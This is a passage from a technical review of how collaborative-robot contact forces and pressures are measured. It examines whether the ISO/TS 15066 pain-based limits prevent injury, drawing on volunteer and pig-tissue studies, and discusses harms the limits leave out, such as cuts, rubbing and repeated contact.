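DGUV says the 75 N/mm spring may be enough for every test if the robot can't reach anyone's head or neck, because changing springs made little difference in practice. But the collision model predicts that tripling the stiffness raises the force of an impact by about 73%. DGUV's observation makes more sense for slow clamping, where the robot's force setting largely determines the reading.

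The device should record at least 1,000 readings per second. DGUV then applies a low-pass filter, which reduces fast vibrations and keeps slower changes. The filter has a cut-off of 100 Hz and a slope of 24 decibels per octave, so a vibration at 200 Hz shrinks to about a sixteenth. COVR's *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021) sets the cut-off at 200 Hz, where about 70% of the same vibration would remain. If a hard gripper makes the device vibrate, testers using different cut-offs can get different peaks from the same blow, but the choice hardly matters for a slow contact.

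### Pressure film

To measure pressure, the tester lays a thin sensor film over the pad. COVR suggests measuring force alone first, since a robot that exceeds the force limit fails regardless of the pressure.

Some films record only the highest pressure during a contact. COVR tells testers to use that single value for both the initial impact and the lasting contact. Suppose a gripper hits the back of the non-dominant hand with 300 N/cm² and then holds it with 100 N/cm². Both pressures are within their limits, 380 and 190 N/cm², but the film records only the 300. The robot therefore fails the test for lasting contact, because 300 is above the limit of 190.

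Film is also much less accurate than a load cell. COVR's gripper protocol allows errors of up to 20% for film and 2% for the load cell, while COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) allows at most 10% for film.

Coarse film can miss a dangerous point. The gripper protocol requires only four sensor cells per square centimetre, so each cell may cover 25 mm². The film in the Mainz pain study, which produced the pressure limits, had cells of about 1 mm². If the tip of a screw presses with 3 N on 1 mm² of skin, the pressure is 300 N/cm², but a 25 mm² cell that carries no other load would average this to 12 N/cm². In practice the pad spreads the load somewhat, but coarse film can still give a lower peak reading than the film used to set the limits.

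Creases in the film cause errors in the other direction, because they show up as pressure peaks. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) found that the film stays smooth on a 7 mm pad of Shore A 70 but wrinkles on the softer pads needed to imitate the body closely. DGUV's pads for the legs, back, upper arm and abdomen are all softer than Shore A 70.

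For rough surfaces, COVR recommends a microfibre cloth up to 0.5 mm thick to remove small pressure peaks. This protects the measurement from artefacts, but it may also hide real peaks that a worker's bare hand would be exposed to.

### Two devices, two readings

In a project that ended in 2020, DGUV's research institute IFA applied identical impact loads to measuring devices from several manufacturers. IFA's *Analysis of force/pressure measuring instruments for uniform evaluation* reports that their readings generally differed by 5% to 10%. This exceeded the manufacturers' stated uncertainty because they had counted only electrical errors, and not mechanical factors such as the mass of the moving plate and the stiffness of the mount. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont later compared three devices in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (2022) and found an average difference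 of 5% in peak force. One configuration also began to oscillate.

These figures come from test benches, where the load is tightly controlled. In a factory, the robot and the person setting up the test add variation. Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, had different laboratories perform the same test because integrators still had no clear procedure for checking their own robots. *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems* (2021) proposed three rounds of such comparisons to make laboratories' results more consistent. ISO/PAS 5672 has since given laboratories a common method, but it sets no requirements for a specific device design, so some of the mechanical differences will probably persist.

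### A reading of 138 N

Suppose a gripper can trap a worker's hand against a fixture, and three test runs give lasting forces of 136, 138 and 137 N. The limit is 140 N. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) used a measuring device with a 75 N/mm spring and, according to its supplier's calibration, a maximum error of 3 N. With that device, a reading of 138 N means the true force is between 135 and 141 N, so it could exceed the limit.

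The installation passes under COVR's rule, which uses the highest of the three values, because 138 is below 140. COVR doesn't require the tester to allow for uncertainty.

A more cautious tester would first subtract the uncertainty from the limit, a margin metrologists call a guard band. With an uncertainty of 3 N, the highest acceptable reading is 137 N and the installation fails by one newton. For the result to hold also on a device that reads 10% higher, the reading can be no more than about 127 N.

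Neither rule follows from the limit. IFA points out that ISO/TS 15066 has no precise provisions on measurement uncertainty. RIA says it does not determine whether any robot complies, and ISO/PAS 5672 does not cover responsibilities for testing. The decision therefore falls to the integrator, who has to declare the installation safe. A customer can write a guard band into the contract, and an accredited laboratory that certifies a pass has to state which decision rule it used. After an accident, an inspector might repeat the test with another device and read 145 N, although the robot has not changed.

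A difference of a few newtons has little effect on the hand, but it matters for the paperwork. The simplest solution is to lower the robot's force setting by about a tenth and test again. This reduces speed only slightly in a clamping contact and avoids an argument about the device.

### A fixed device and a free hand

DGUV and COVR both use a fixed measuring device, even for free impacts, because this makes the results reproducible. However, a hand in open space moves away when the robot hits it, while the fixed device stays in place like a trapped hand, so its readings are too high for free impacts.

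According to the collision model, a fixed device as stiff as the hand would record 3.2 times the force on a free hand when struck by the Panda arm at the same speed. At the speed that produces the permitted 280 N on a free hand, it would record about 900 N, which is above the 500 N maximum of the device that Svarny and colleagues used. An integrator who compares the uncorrected reading with the 280 N limit would have to run the robot at less than a third of that speed.

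ISO/PAS 5672 gives testers two ways to account for this. They can use a device whose measuring unit is free to move, or keep the device fixed and convert the result. In the collision model, converting the result means multiplying it by √(mₕ / (mₕ + mᵣ)), where mₕ and mᵣ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For the Panda and a hand, this factor is 0.31, so a fixed reading of 450 N corresponds to about 141 N on a free hand.

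The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of the robot's mass. Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kg for the same arm, which raises the factor to 0.41, so the same 450 N reading corresponds to 186 N.

### Correcting for stiffness

Even for a trapped body part, the measuring device is what Behrens and Zimmermann call an "inaccurate surrogate for humans". They worked out the stiffness of 24 body locations from pendulum impacts on volunteers and compared it with the stiffness of measuring devices. A pad and a spring in series are softer than either alone, so a 75 N/mm spring with a hard pad behaves like a spring of only 47.5 N/mm, which is close to the 48 N/mm of the back of the hand. But the stiffness was 233 N/mm at the forehead and 144 N/mm at the shin, while the stiffest combination of spring and pad reached only 74 N/mm.

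IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a spreadsheet with a guideline, corrects for this difference. It doesn't correct for recoil. The idea is that the device should absorb the same energy as the body part would at its limit:

1. The robot notices a contact only above a certain force, F_D, which IFA sets at 50 N by default.
2. The spreadsheet calculates the energy E that the body part absorbs as the force rises from F_D to the limit.
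3. A device of stiffness k absorbs (F² − F_D²) / (2k) as the force rises from F_D to F.
4. Setting this equal to E gives the limit for the device: **F = √(F_D² + 2kE)**.

For the back of the hand, E is about 642 N·mm. With k at 47.6 N/mm, F comes to 252 N, which IFA rounds to 250 N in its published example. The formula gives these results for four body locations, based on newer limits for brief contact that the Fraunhofer IFF institute derived from tests on volunteers:

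| Body location | Limit on the body (N) | Spring in the device (N/mm) | Equivalent limit on the device (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 250 | 75 | 252 |
| Upper arm, over the bone | 160 | 25 | 151 |
| Shoulder muscle | 130 | 25 | 175 |
| Forehead | 130 | 150 | 83 |

The shoulder muscle is softer than the device and absorbs more energy before it reaches 130 N, so a device reading of up to 175 N is acceptable. The forehead barely compresses, so the device reads only 83 N when it has absorbed as much energy as the forehead does at 130 N. A tester who compared the reading directly with 130 N would accept a blow with more than three times the energy the forehead absorbs at its limit.

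IFA warns that conversions between very different stiffnesses aren't always biomechanically meaningful, so the forehead figure shows the direction of the error better than its size. The spreadsheet also doesn't account for how the robot's controller reacts, so IFA recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft device. IFA's guideline was still a beta version in November 2022.

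Behrens and Zimmermann argue that new limits also require new device settings. The stiffnesses in ISO/TS 15066 come from the same literature survey as its force limits, and nobody had verified them experimentally.

### Five hours for three points

Kirschner and colleagues timed their own tests. Setting up the device and robot took about half an hour. Finding the highest permissible speed took about six trials of 0.02 hours each, including three repeats per trial, and five speed changes of 0.05 hours each. This adds up to 0.87 hours for one contact point and one body part. Testing three contact points for two body parts takes six times as long, or 5.22 hours.

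That total may be a little high, because it includes a new half-hour set-up for each body part, even at the same point. Without the repeated set-ups, it would be about 3.7 hours. But the total leaves out pressure measurements and any changes to the robot's path. COVR also asks for a separate test of every combination of tool, workpiece and safety setting. A gripper that could hit someone either empty or holding a workpiece would double the number of tests.

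A day of testing is a small expense for a robot that does the same job for five years, but a firm that reprograms a cell every week would spend about 260 hours on testing in a 50-week year, at 5.22 hours each time. The COVR protocol for trapped body parts requires a new validation after any change to the program, while under COVR's gripper protocol, published a month earlier, one may be necessary. DGUV also lists a change of program as a reason to measure again. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that repeated validation makes flexible workspaces with collaborative robots uneconomical.

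DGUV allows integrators to measure only a few selected contacts if they have planned the application and the robot's paths well. Force maps can also shorten the search for a suitable speed. Svarny and colleagues needed 27 measurements per robot to build one, or 81 with each taken three times, and a firm with many identical arms could use the same map for all of them. But a map made with one flange or tool is little help in predicting the pressure under another, so a new gripper still needs its own test.

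An integrator could also test the cell at the highest speed, force and payload that its locked safety settings permit. Later programs that stay within those settings and use the same tool and contact points should produce no greater force, although a strict reading of COVR's protocol would still require a new test. The robot would have to run slowly enough to pass in the worst case, even during the many movements that could safely be faster.

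## Whether limits based on pain prevent injury

A robot that keeps to the contact limits can still cause pain, because its pressure can exceed many people's pain thresholds. The limits should still prevent injury if, as assumed, a blunt load causes pain before it does damage. Volunteer tests support this assumption fairly well for slow pressing on healthy adults, but the evidence for impacts is thinner. The main study that continued until an injury appeared covered 22 people and four places on the hand and arm, and pain limits did not give enough protection at all four.

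### The gap between pain and injury

Everyone gets the same pressure limits, which ISO set at the level where about three quarters of the Mainz volunteers had already felt pain. People who feel pain below the limit escape injury only if their tissue can take a good deal more than the load that first hurts. Preventing injury therefore depends on the size of the gap between pain and injury, as well as on pain coming first. The order alone would be enough if a robot could stop at each person's own pain threshold.

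Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, cite initial findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load that causes pain. If everyone bruised at exactly three times their own pain threshold, a robot pressing on the jaw muscle at the pressure limit would bruise the most sensitive tenth of the Mainz volunteers. But people who feel pain at lower pressures don't necessarily bruise at lower pressures, and pain tests alone can't show whether they do.

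The force limits come from literature on slight injuries, so in principle they don't depend on pain, but researchers have also compared them with pain measurements. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO acknowledges in ISO/TS 15066 that its limits come from restricted data and may change.

### Why committees chose pain, and KAN's objection

Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons for basing the limits on pain. Nobody had accurate data on the loads that cause minor injuries, partly because such data are ethically difficult to collect, and researchers believed that pain begins at lower loads than injury does.

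The German occupational safety body KAN commissioned Behrens, Lerez and colleagues to search for existing data. KAN (2014) reports that the team evaluated 1,036 papers and found only 37 relevant to assessing the mechanical risks of these robots. The resulting study, *Biomechanische Belastungsgrenzen* (Behrens, Lerez and colleagues, 2014), proposed two new classes of harm for machinery standards. Class S0 would cover small bruises and swellings that heal without treatment and leave the skin unbroken. Class H would cover harmless contacts that cause no pain.

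KAN argued that standards should define the boundary between the classes by the mechanical load rather than by the pain it causes.

A pain threshold depends on what researchers tell their volunteers, which is a point in KAN's favour. In Mainz, volunteers pressed a button when they felt barely noticeable pain, and the researchers called this the pain threshold. Park and colleagues used the same term but told their volunteers to wait until the pain reached 4 or 5 out of 10, which the researchers compared to half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door.

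However, the contact limits are already mechanical loads, and pain only helps a committee choose the number. Under KAN's approach, the committee would still need to know which load causes damage. Computer models could supply some of this evidence. DGUV's *Study of the incidence of lacerations caused by blunt trauma* modeled when skin would tear based on how far it stretched, and used pig tissue to fill gaps in the data for checking the model. A similar model for bruising would address KAN's objection more directly than another pain study.

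There is also some disagreement about how much harm to allow. Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots*, a summary of the institute's research, reports that accident insurers, robot users and manufacturers agree that an accidental contact may cause at most a harmless minor injury, such as slight swelling or a small bruise. A limit at the onset of pain would be stricter.

### Pain tests at 28 points on the body

Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF and doctors in Magdeburg ran the largest set of pain tests after those in Mainz. They tested 112 people at 28 of the 29 points in the ISO table. The doctors ruled out the remaining point, the neck muscle, because nerves that control vital functions run close to it.

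Different groups of the 112 volunteers took different tests, so the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. Most of the results come from about 40 people, but those for impacts on the head, chest and abdomen come from at most 20, and the clamping pressures come from 11. Previously, only estimates existed for the chest and abdomen. DGUV's *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration FP 430* (2022) explains that the insurer BGHM considered these estimates plausible but wanted volunteer tests to confirm them.

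In the clamping tests, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the body at 1 mm per second until the volunteer moved a switch. In the impact tests, a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the strapped-down body part at speeds that rose in steps of 0.05 m/s, or 0.01 m/s for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". The team took the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one as the threshold. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

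The team measured force thresholds with a foam disc 30 mm across, and pressure thresholds with a metal block the same shape as the Mainz plunger. Like ISO, it set its proposed limits at the third quartile of the pain thresholds. The table compares the proposed force limits with ISO's, in newtons. A range means the pain limits differ between points in the same region.

| Body region | Clamping: ISO | Clamping: pain tests | Impact: ISO | Impact: pain tests |
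|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 60–110 | 130 | 90–150 |
| Face | 65 | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Neck (lowest vertebra) | 150 | 50 | 300 | 70 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 60–110 | 420 | 100–180 |
| Chest | 140 | 60–80 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 90 | 360 | 140 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 70–100 | 300 | 110–150 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 80–100 | 320 | 140–180 |
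| Hand and fingers | 140 | 120–160 | 280 | 250–390 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 140–160 | 440 | 200–270 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 130–150 | 260 | 260 |

The two sets of limits roughly agree for the hand and lower leg, and for impacts to the face. In most other regions, ISO allows considerably more force than is needed to hurt three quarters of people. For impacts to the neck vertebra and the shoulder joint, it allows more than four times that force.

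The tests also show that ISO's factor of two for brief contact is only a rough approximation. On average, people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in clamping, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the body point. For pressure, the ratio averaged 2.8 and ranged from 1.4 to 5.6.

The force limits are supposed to mark the onset of slight injury, so they can exceed the pain limits without being wrong. They would be too high if they also exceeded the load that injures. None of the 112 volunteers suffered even a slight injury, but the tests stopped at the first pain, well below most of ISO's force limits, so they don't show whether loads at those limits injure people.

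The threefold gap between pain and bruising gives a rough idea. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the full report on these tests, list the median impact forces at which pain began:

| Body point | Median pain threshold (N) | Three times the median (N) | ISO impact limit (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 188 | 565 | 280 |
| Thigh muscle | 155 | 465 | 440 |
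| Breastbone | 68 | 203 | 280 |
| Abdominal muscle | 51 | 152 | 220 |
| Shoulder joint | 81 | 244 | 420 |

If the threefold gap applied everywhere, the ISO limit would protect the hand by a wide margin, but a blow at the limit would bruise the typical person on the breastbone, abdomen or shoulder. This is an extrapolation, because the evidence on bruising comes mostly from the limbs. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an overview of injury research for robotics, lists four studies of bruising: one on the hand and arm, one on a finger, one on the legs and one on soft tissue in general. A broad robot arm may also need more force than a 30 mm disc to cause pain or a bruise.

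### Doubts about the Mainz pressures

The Magdeburg team had 11 people repeat the Mainz clamping tests with the same kind of metal block. They felt pain at similar forces to those in Mainz, but at much lower peak pressures. The pressure threshold to cover nine in ten people at the abdominal muscle is 335 N/cm² in the Mainz data and 49 N/cm² in the Magdeburg data. Across all the points, these thresholds were on average 181% higher in the Mainz data than in the Magdeburg data, while those from Park and colleagues in Korea were only 20% higher than Magdeburg's.

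Similar forces on the same shape of block should produce similar pressures, so the difference probably comes from how each team measured and processed the pressure. Behrens and Pliske don't believe the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommend replacing them. Their own pressures are also open to doubt, because the group was small and the film left gaps at the corners of the block. The team filled these gaps with estimates and ran out of money for the computer analysis that might have checked them.

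If the Magdeburg values are more accurate, the ISO pressure limits are much further above the onset of pain than the committee intended. For clamping on the abdomen, ISO allows 140 N/cm², nearly three times the 50 N/cm² that the Magdeburg team proposes.

### Pressing until volunteers can bear no more

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes Korean tests in which an operator pressed on 40 men in their twenties, at all 29 body points, past the onset of pain and until they could bear no more. The force at that limit ranged from 2.4 times the force at pain onset at the kneecap to about 6 times at the wrist end of the forearm.

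The team photographed the skin at least a day later and asked about lingering pain after 24 to 48 hours. A few men had minor bruises, and a specialist judged that none of them needed treatment. According to the article's text, no skin reaction reached grade 3 on a scale of 0 to 5, but a caption labels two sample photographs as grade 3, meaning purple patches from bleeding under the skin.

This is the best evidence that slow pressing hurts long before it does serious damage. At 28 of the 29 points, ISO's clamping force limit was below the force that three quarters of the men could no longer bear. Its pressure limit was below the corresponding pressure at all 29.

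It also shows how painful a permitted contact can be. On the pelvic bone, three quarters of the men had reached the most pain they could bear by 178 N, just below the ISO limit of 180 N. On the palm of the non-dominant hand, three quarters had reached it by 273 N/cm², just above the limit of 260 N/cm², although pressures from different laboratories are hard to compare. A robot could therefore stay within the limits and cause nearly unbearable pain without leaving much of a mark.

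The operator also released the men as soon as they wanted to stop, but a robot that has trapped someone may keep pressing. These tests can't show what the same force does after several minutes.

### Raising the impact until a bruise appears

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023), in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*, point out that nobody had verified the assumption that pain limits prevent injury. They used a pendulum to strike 22 volunteers at four places on the hand and arm, and raised the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared.

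From the results, the researchers calculated injury limits, set at the load that would give a quarter of people a bruise or swelling (the 25th percentile). They compared these with existing pain limits and concluded that the pain limits give suitable protection against impact injuries, though "not for all body locations".

This test is fairly lenient, even where the pain limits passed, because contact at a pain limit just below the injury limit could still bruise almost a quarter of people. A stricter test would compare the pain limits with the load that injures one person in twenty, but doing that reliably would have required more than 22 volunteers.

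The exceptions all occurred at four places on the hand and arm. If pain limits don't always prevent injury there, it is hard to assume that they prevent it at the abdomen or neck, where nobody has run a comparable test. However, the injuries were only bruises and swellings, which the insurers and manufacturers were prepared to accept after an accidental contact.

### Shape and size of the contact

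The Korean group that measured the greatest bearable pain also tested impacts, on body parts that could move. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, used a 13 kg pendulum to strike 37 men on the shoulder muscle and thigh. They used two aluminium shapes, a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm and a wedge with an edge rounded to 5 mm, and capped the speed at 2 m/s. This table gives the forces at which three quarters of the men had felt pain, next to the values from Magdeburg:

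| Body point | ISO impact limit (N) | Cylinder (N) | Wedge (N) | Magdeburg foam disc (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder muscle | 300 | 272 | 168 | 115 |
| Thigh | 440 | 311 | 255 | 204 |

The force that hurts the shoulder muscle thus varies more than twofold between set-ups. The Magdeburg team strapped the body parts down, which may explain part of the difference. For the wedge on the thigh, the highest threshold among the volunteers was 358 N, well below ISO's limit of 440 N.

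Han and colleagues saw two cases of reddened skin and no bruises, but they photographed the skin right after impact, and a bruise can take a day to show. Park and colleagues also took their 4,050 photographs right after each press, though no volunteers reported marks that lasted until the next day.

In the tests by Lucas and colleagues described earlier, causing pain took more force with a medium-sized metal plunger than with a smaller or larger one. Just above the elbow, the average force divided by the plunger's area was about 40 N/cm² for the smallest plunger, 32 N/cm² for the middle one and 6 N/cm² for the largest. These are average pressures, not the peak pressures that ISO limits, but they suggest that a single pressure limit can't mark the onset of pain for every size of contact.

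A pressure limit that suited the two smaller plungers would be much too high for the largest. ISO's force limit is supposed to be the stricter one for large contacts, but for the upper arm it is 150 N, nearly five times the 32 N at which the largest plunger began to cause pain.

Lucas and colleagues then repeated the tests after numbing the skin with an anaesthetic cream, so that volunteers mainly felt pain from deeper tissue. Above the elbow, the force needed to cause pain with the largest plunger rose from 32 to 77 N. Causing pain with the smallest plunger also took more force at every point, but numbing made no significant difference with the middle plunger.

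Pain from small and large contacts therefore seems to start in the skin, while pain from medium ones may start in deeper tissue. The researchers argue that limits based on skin pain would be enough, because skin pain always begins at much lower loads than pain in deeper tissue. Their results with the medium-sized plunger don't fit this. ISO's pressure limits come from a plunger of that size, so they may reflect pain in a different tissue from the one that hurts first with a smaller or larger tool.

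These results need confirmation because they come from only 11 men and a hand-operated device. In the larger Magdeburg tests, a big contact surface needed more force to cause pain than a medium one, not less. At the same point above the elbow, pain began at an average of 59 N with the 30 mm disc and 38 N with the smaller metal block. But the disc was soft foam, while Lucas and colleagues used hard metal, so padding may matter more than size.

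### Differences between people

Park and colleagues tested 90 men aged 20 to 50 at 15 points. These were their pain thresholds at the back of the non-dominant hand:

| Share of men who had felt pain | Peak pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|
| Most sensitive man | 74 |
| 10% | 129 |
| 25% | 151 |
| 50% | 189 |
| 75% | 234 |
| 90% | 288 |
| Least sensitive man | 429 |

The least sensitive man tolerated nearly six times as much pressure as the most sensitive. ISO's limit here, 190 N/cm², is almost exactly the median threshold. On the palm, the limit is 260 N/cm², higher than the threshold of any of the 90 men.

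Readings from the same person also vary between tries, but less than readings from different people. In the tests by Lucas and colleagues, a volunteer's three readings typically varied by about 14%. Park and colleagues found poor repeatability at the back of the hand, so some of the spread in the table is probably measurement error.

**Sex.** In the 2022 pain study, Behrens and colleagues found a significant difference between men and women in almost half of their comparisons. Men's thresholds for impacts on the thigh were about 60% higher than women's. In their model, the third quartile is about 152 N for women and 248 N for men, so ISO's 440 N is nearly three times the women's value. They found no consistent difference at the back of the hand, but most of their impact tests included only 16 women. All the Korean volunteers and all of Lucas and colleagues' volunteers were men.

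Studies disagree on how sensitivity to pain changes with age. In Park and colleagues' study, men under 30 had pain thresholds 3% to 33% lower than older men's at every point tested. Lucas and colleagues cite other research in which older people were more sensitive. Injury could follow a different pattern from pain, since skin becomes more vulnerable with age. If older workers bruise more easily but feel pain at the same load, the limits leave a smaller gap between pain and injury. The men tested up to the greatest pain they could bear were all under 30, so their results don't show whether this gap shrinks with age.

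The Magdeburg team initially wanted at least 30% of its volunteers to be manual workers, in case they were less sensitive to pain. Behrens and Pliske report no significant difference between manual workers and other volunteers, whereas metalworkers in the Mainz study tended to have higher thresholds. Behrens and Pliske also found that the dominant hand was less sensitive. For impacts on the back of the hand, the third quartile of the pain thresholds was 316 N on the dominant side and 253 N on the other.

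ISO's limits apply to each contact separately, so they don't account for damage that builds up over repeated contacts. The Magdeburg team waited at least 45 seconds between presses and about 5 seconds between impacts, and found no clear evidence in earlier research that repeated loads at such intervals change the pain threshold. But the Mainz team attributed the bruises in its study to repeated pressing at the same spot, so damage may build up even if pain doesn't.

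The studies also excluded people with various illnesses. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may not notice a robot pressing on them and may be slow to pull away, but the force limit works whether or not they feel pain. Blood-thinning drugs are more of a problem for the limits, because they make people bruise more easily without making a blow hurt more.

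## Harms the limits leave out

The contact limits cover a blunt surface pressing on or striking a working adult, one contact at a time. A robot can also cut people, scrape their skin, bump the same arm hundreds of times a shift or push someone off a step. Keeping the force below 140 N doesn't rule out any of these harms.

ISO/TC 199, the ISO committee for general machinery safety, has drafted its own contact limits and tried to cover some of these harms. These limits are far lower than those for robots.

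### A stricter draft from another committee

ISO's draft technical report ISO/DTR 21260 (2025) covers contact with the moving parts of any machine. The committee sorts contacts by type and by frequency. A machine may reach the lower limits any number of times, but the higher ones at most once a day with the same person. The committee intends the lower limits to prevent pain. With the higher ones it accepts more force and, for brief contacts, a greater risk of minor bruises. This table compares them with the ISO/TS 15066 limits for the hand:

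| Contact | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped hand, ISO/TS 15066 | 140 | 190–300 |
| Trapping, draft, at most once a day | 43 | 54 |
| Trapping, draft, any frequency | 22 | 28 |
| Brief blow to the hand, ISO/TS 15066 | 280 | 380–600 |
| Brief blow, draft, at most once a day | 120 | 150 |
| Brief blow, draft, any frequency | 44 | 56 |

A robot may therefore squeeze a hand with more than six times the force that the draft allows for frequent contact. Part of the gap arises because the draft has one set of limits for everything up to and including the shoulders, so the limits for the hand must also suit the abdomen, where people feel pain at much lower forces.

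Contact area explains more of the difference between the draft's force limits and the robot force limits. Each force limit in the draft is almost exactly the pressure limit multiplied by 0.8 cm², the smallest contact area the committee considers and about the size of a shirt button. The robot force limits also apply to broad contacts.

ISO/TS 15066 limits peak pressure, while the draft, judging by its arithmetic, seems to use the average over the contact area. In the Mainz pain tests, the peak pressure on the back of the non-dominant hand was about six times the average. If pressure were equally uneven across a button-sized contact, it would reach the robot limit of 190 N/cm² at a force of about 25 N, close to the draft's 22 N. The two limits may therefore be similar for small, hard objects, but they differ for a wide, padded arm, where the robot limit is 140 N and the draft's table still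 gives 22 N.

The draft is not binding. The vote on it closed on 18 September 2025, and on 6 October ISO referred it back to the committee. A standards catalogue gives 14 February 2026 as the completion date for that stage, but in May 2026 the catalogue still listed the report as unpublished. CEN, the European standards body, has abandoned its parallel version of ISO's earlier draft.

That earlier draft, which ISO circulated in 2018, was meant to become a full standard with binding language, whereas a technical report can only inform. The 2018 draft also gave priority to limits in standards for particular machines. Under that rule, the robot limits would still apply to robots even if ISO published the stricter numbers.

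### Sharp edges and points

ISO/TS 15066 tells integrators to avoid sharp contacts but leaves them to decide what is sharp. The 2025 draft's limits for pressing and striking apply only if edges have a radius of at least 0.3 mm and corners a radius of at least 4 mm, which an inspector can check with a gauge. Neither document sets limits for sharper contacts.

Some evidence on sharp objects comes from pig feet. In 2024, Kirschner and colleagues mounted metal shapes on a pendulum that stood in for the robot. It struck pig feet on a second pendulum, which could swing away like a person's arm. The robot pendulum had an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg. These are the shares of impacts that cut the skin, where a range covers a lighter arm (2.6 kg) and a heavier one (6.4 kg):

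| Aluminium shape | Up to 0.5 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 0% | 0–8% | 20–32% |
| Sheet, 1.5 mm thick | 0% | 6% | 40–41% |
| Pointed corner | 0–17% | 25–32% | 54–63% |

The researchers conclude that cuts and deeper injuries are unlikely below 0.5 m/s. The results for the wedge and the sheet fit this conclusion, but the pointed corner cut the heavier arm in one of six tests. For comparison, the ISO collision formula allows the Panda arm to approach a free hand at 1.39 m/s if only the force limit applies.

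The force readings were a poor guide to injury. With the heavier arm, the corner cut the skin at an average of 448 N, but the forces varied by 246 N either way. Some cuts probably happened below 280 N, the limit for a brief blow to the hand. But the sensor took only 300 readings a second, so it may have missed the highest forces in such short impacts.

A hand that can move away is much harder to cut than a trapped one. In the group's earlier tests on fixed pig claws, the same shapes easily cut the skin at 0.25 m/s and above. When the limb could recoil, injury required more than twice the robot mass and speed.

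Many impacts left an imprint on the dead pig tissue, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these imprints would have become bruises in a living person.

### Eyes and throat

The eye has no limit of its own because nobody can ethically measure how hard a robot may press on a volunteer's. But it is part of the face, which has a limit of 65 N that corresponds to a measuring point on the jaw muscle. An integrator who looks up the limit for the face could approve a contact that lands on the eye.

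ISO's 2018 draft forbade any contact with the eye or within 50 mm of it. Together, the zones around the two eyes cover the nose and much of the forehead and cheeks. By 2025 the committee required designers to prevent all contact above the shoulders, which also protects the larynx.

The robot committee kept its limits for the face and skull. It also requires integrators to prevent contact with the eyes, larynx and face where this is "reasonably practicable", according to the trade article *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices*. "Reasonably practicable" is an open-ended standard, unlike a numeric rule such as a 50 mm distance, and it applies to the parts of the body where a mistake is most serious.

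### Scraping and rubbing

When a robot slides along the skin, it pulls sideways as well as pressing inwards. The sideways force per unit of area is called shear stress, and the limits in ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 include no value for it.

A robot could stay well within its pressure limit and still scrape the skin. In the 2025 draft, ISO allows a shear stress of 5 N/cm² for a single slide. For rubbing once a second, the limit falls to 2.5 N/cm² over 30 minutes. If a plastic cover slid along a forearm with a sideways force half the pressing force, it would reach 5 N/cm² of shear at a pressure of only 10 N/cm². The robot limit for the forearm muscle is 180 N/cm², which is much higher even after allowing for the difference between peak and average pressure.

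With sharp objects, a sliding blow turns out to be less dangerous than a straight one. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, repeated the pendulum tests with the metal shapes striking at an angle and sliding along the pig skin. They ran 1,080 tests at speeds of 1 to 2 m/s:

| Injury | 45° impact | 70° impact |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cut | 27 | 80 |
| Skin abrasion | 31 | 19 |
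| Tendon injury | 1 | 6 |

At 45°, 11% of impacts caused an injury, compared with 19% at 70°, which is closer to perpendicular. Injuring the skin took more than twice as much energy in a sliding impact as in a perpendicular one. The team therefore recommends testing the perpendicular impact as the worst case for a free hand. But abrasions appeared only in the sliding tests, and none of these tests covered slow, all-day rubbing.

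### Contact that repeats or lasts

A robot that brushes a worker's forearm once a minute touches that person 420 times in seven hours of work. It has the same force limit as a robot that accidentally touches someone once a year.

While ISO was still drafting the limits, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, funded a review of them. *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* examined whether the limits were likely to protect people adequately. Robinson (2023), in *Be on guard for cobot safety*, summarises the review's findings, including that the criteria for acceptable collisions leave out the frequency of injury. HSE notes that the review's conclusions do not necessarily reflect its own policy. The published limits still make no allowance for frequency.

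More frequent contact raises the chance that one of the contacts causes an injury, which an integrator can consider in the risk assessment. Small loads may also add up in the tissue, as the bruises from repeated pressing in Mainz suggest. The risk assessment can't easily account for this, because nobody has measured how many contacts at a given force it takes to cause an injury.

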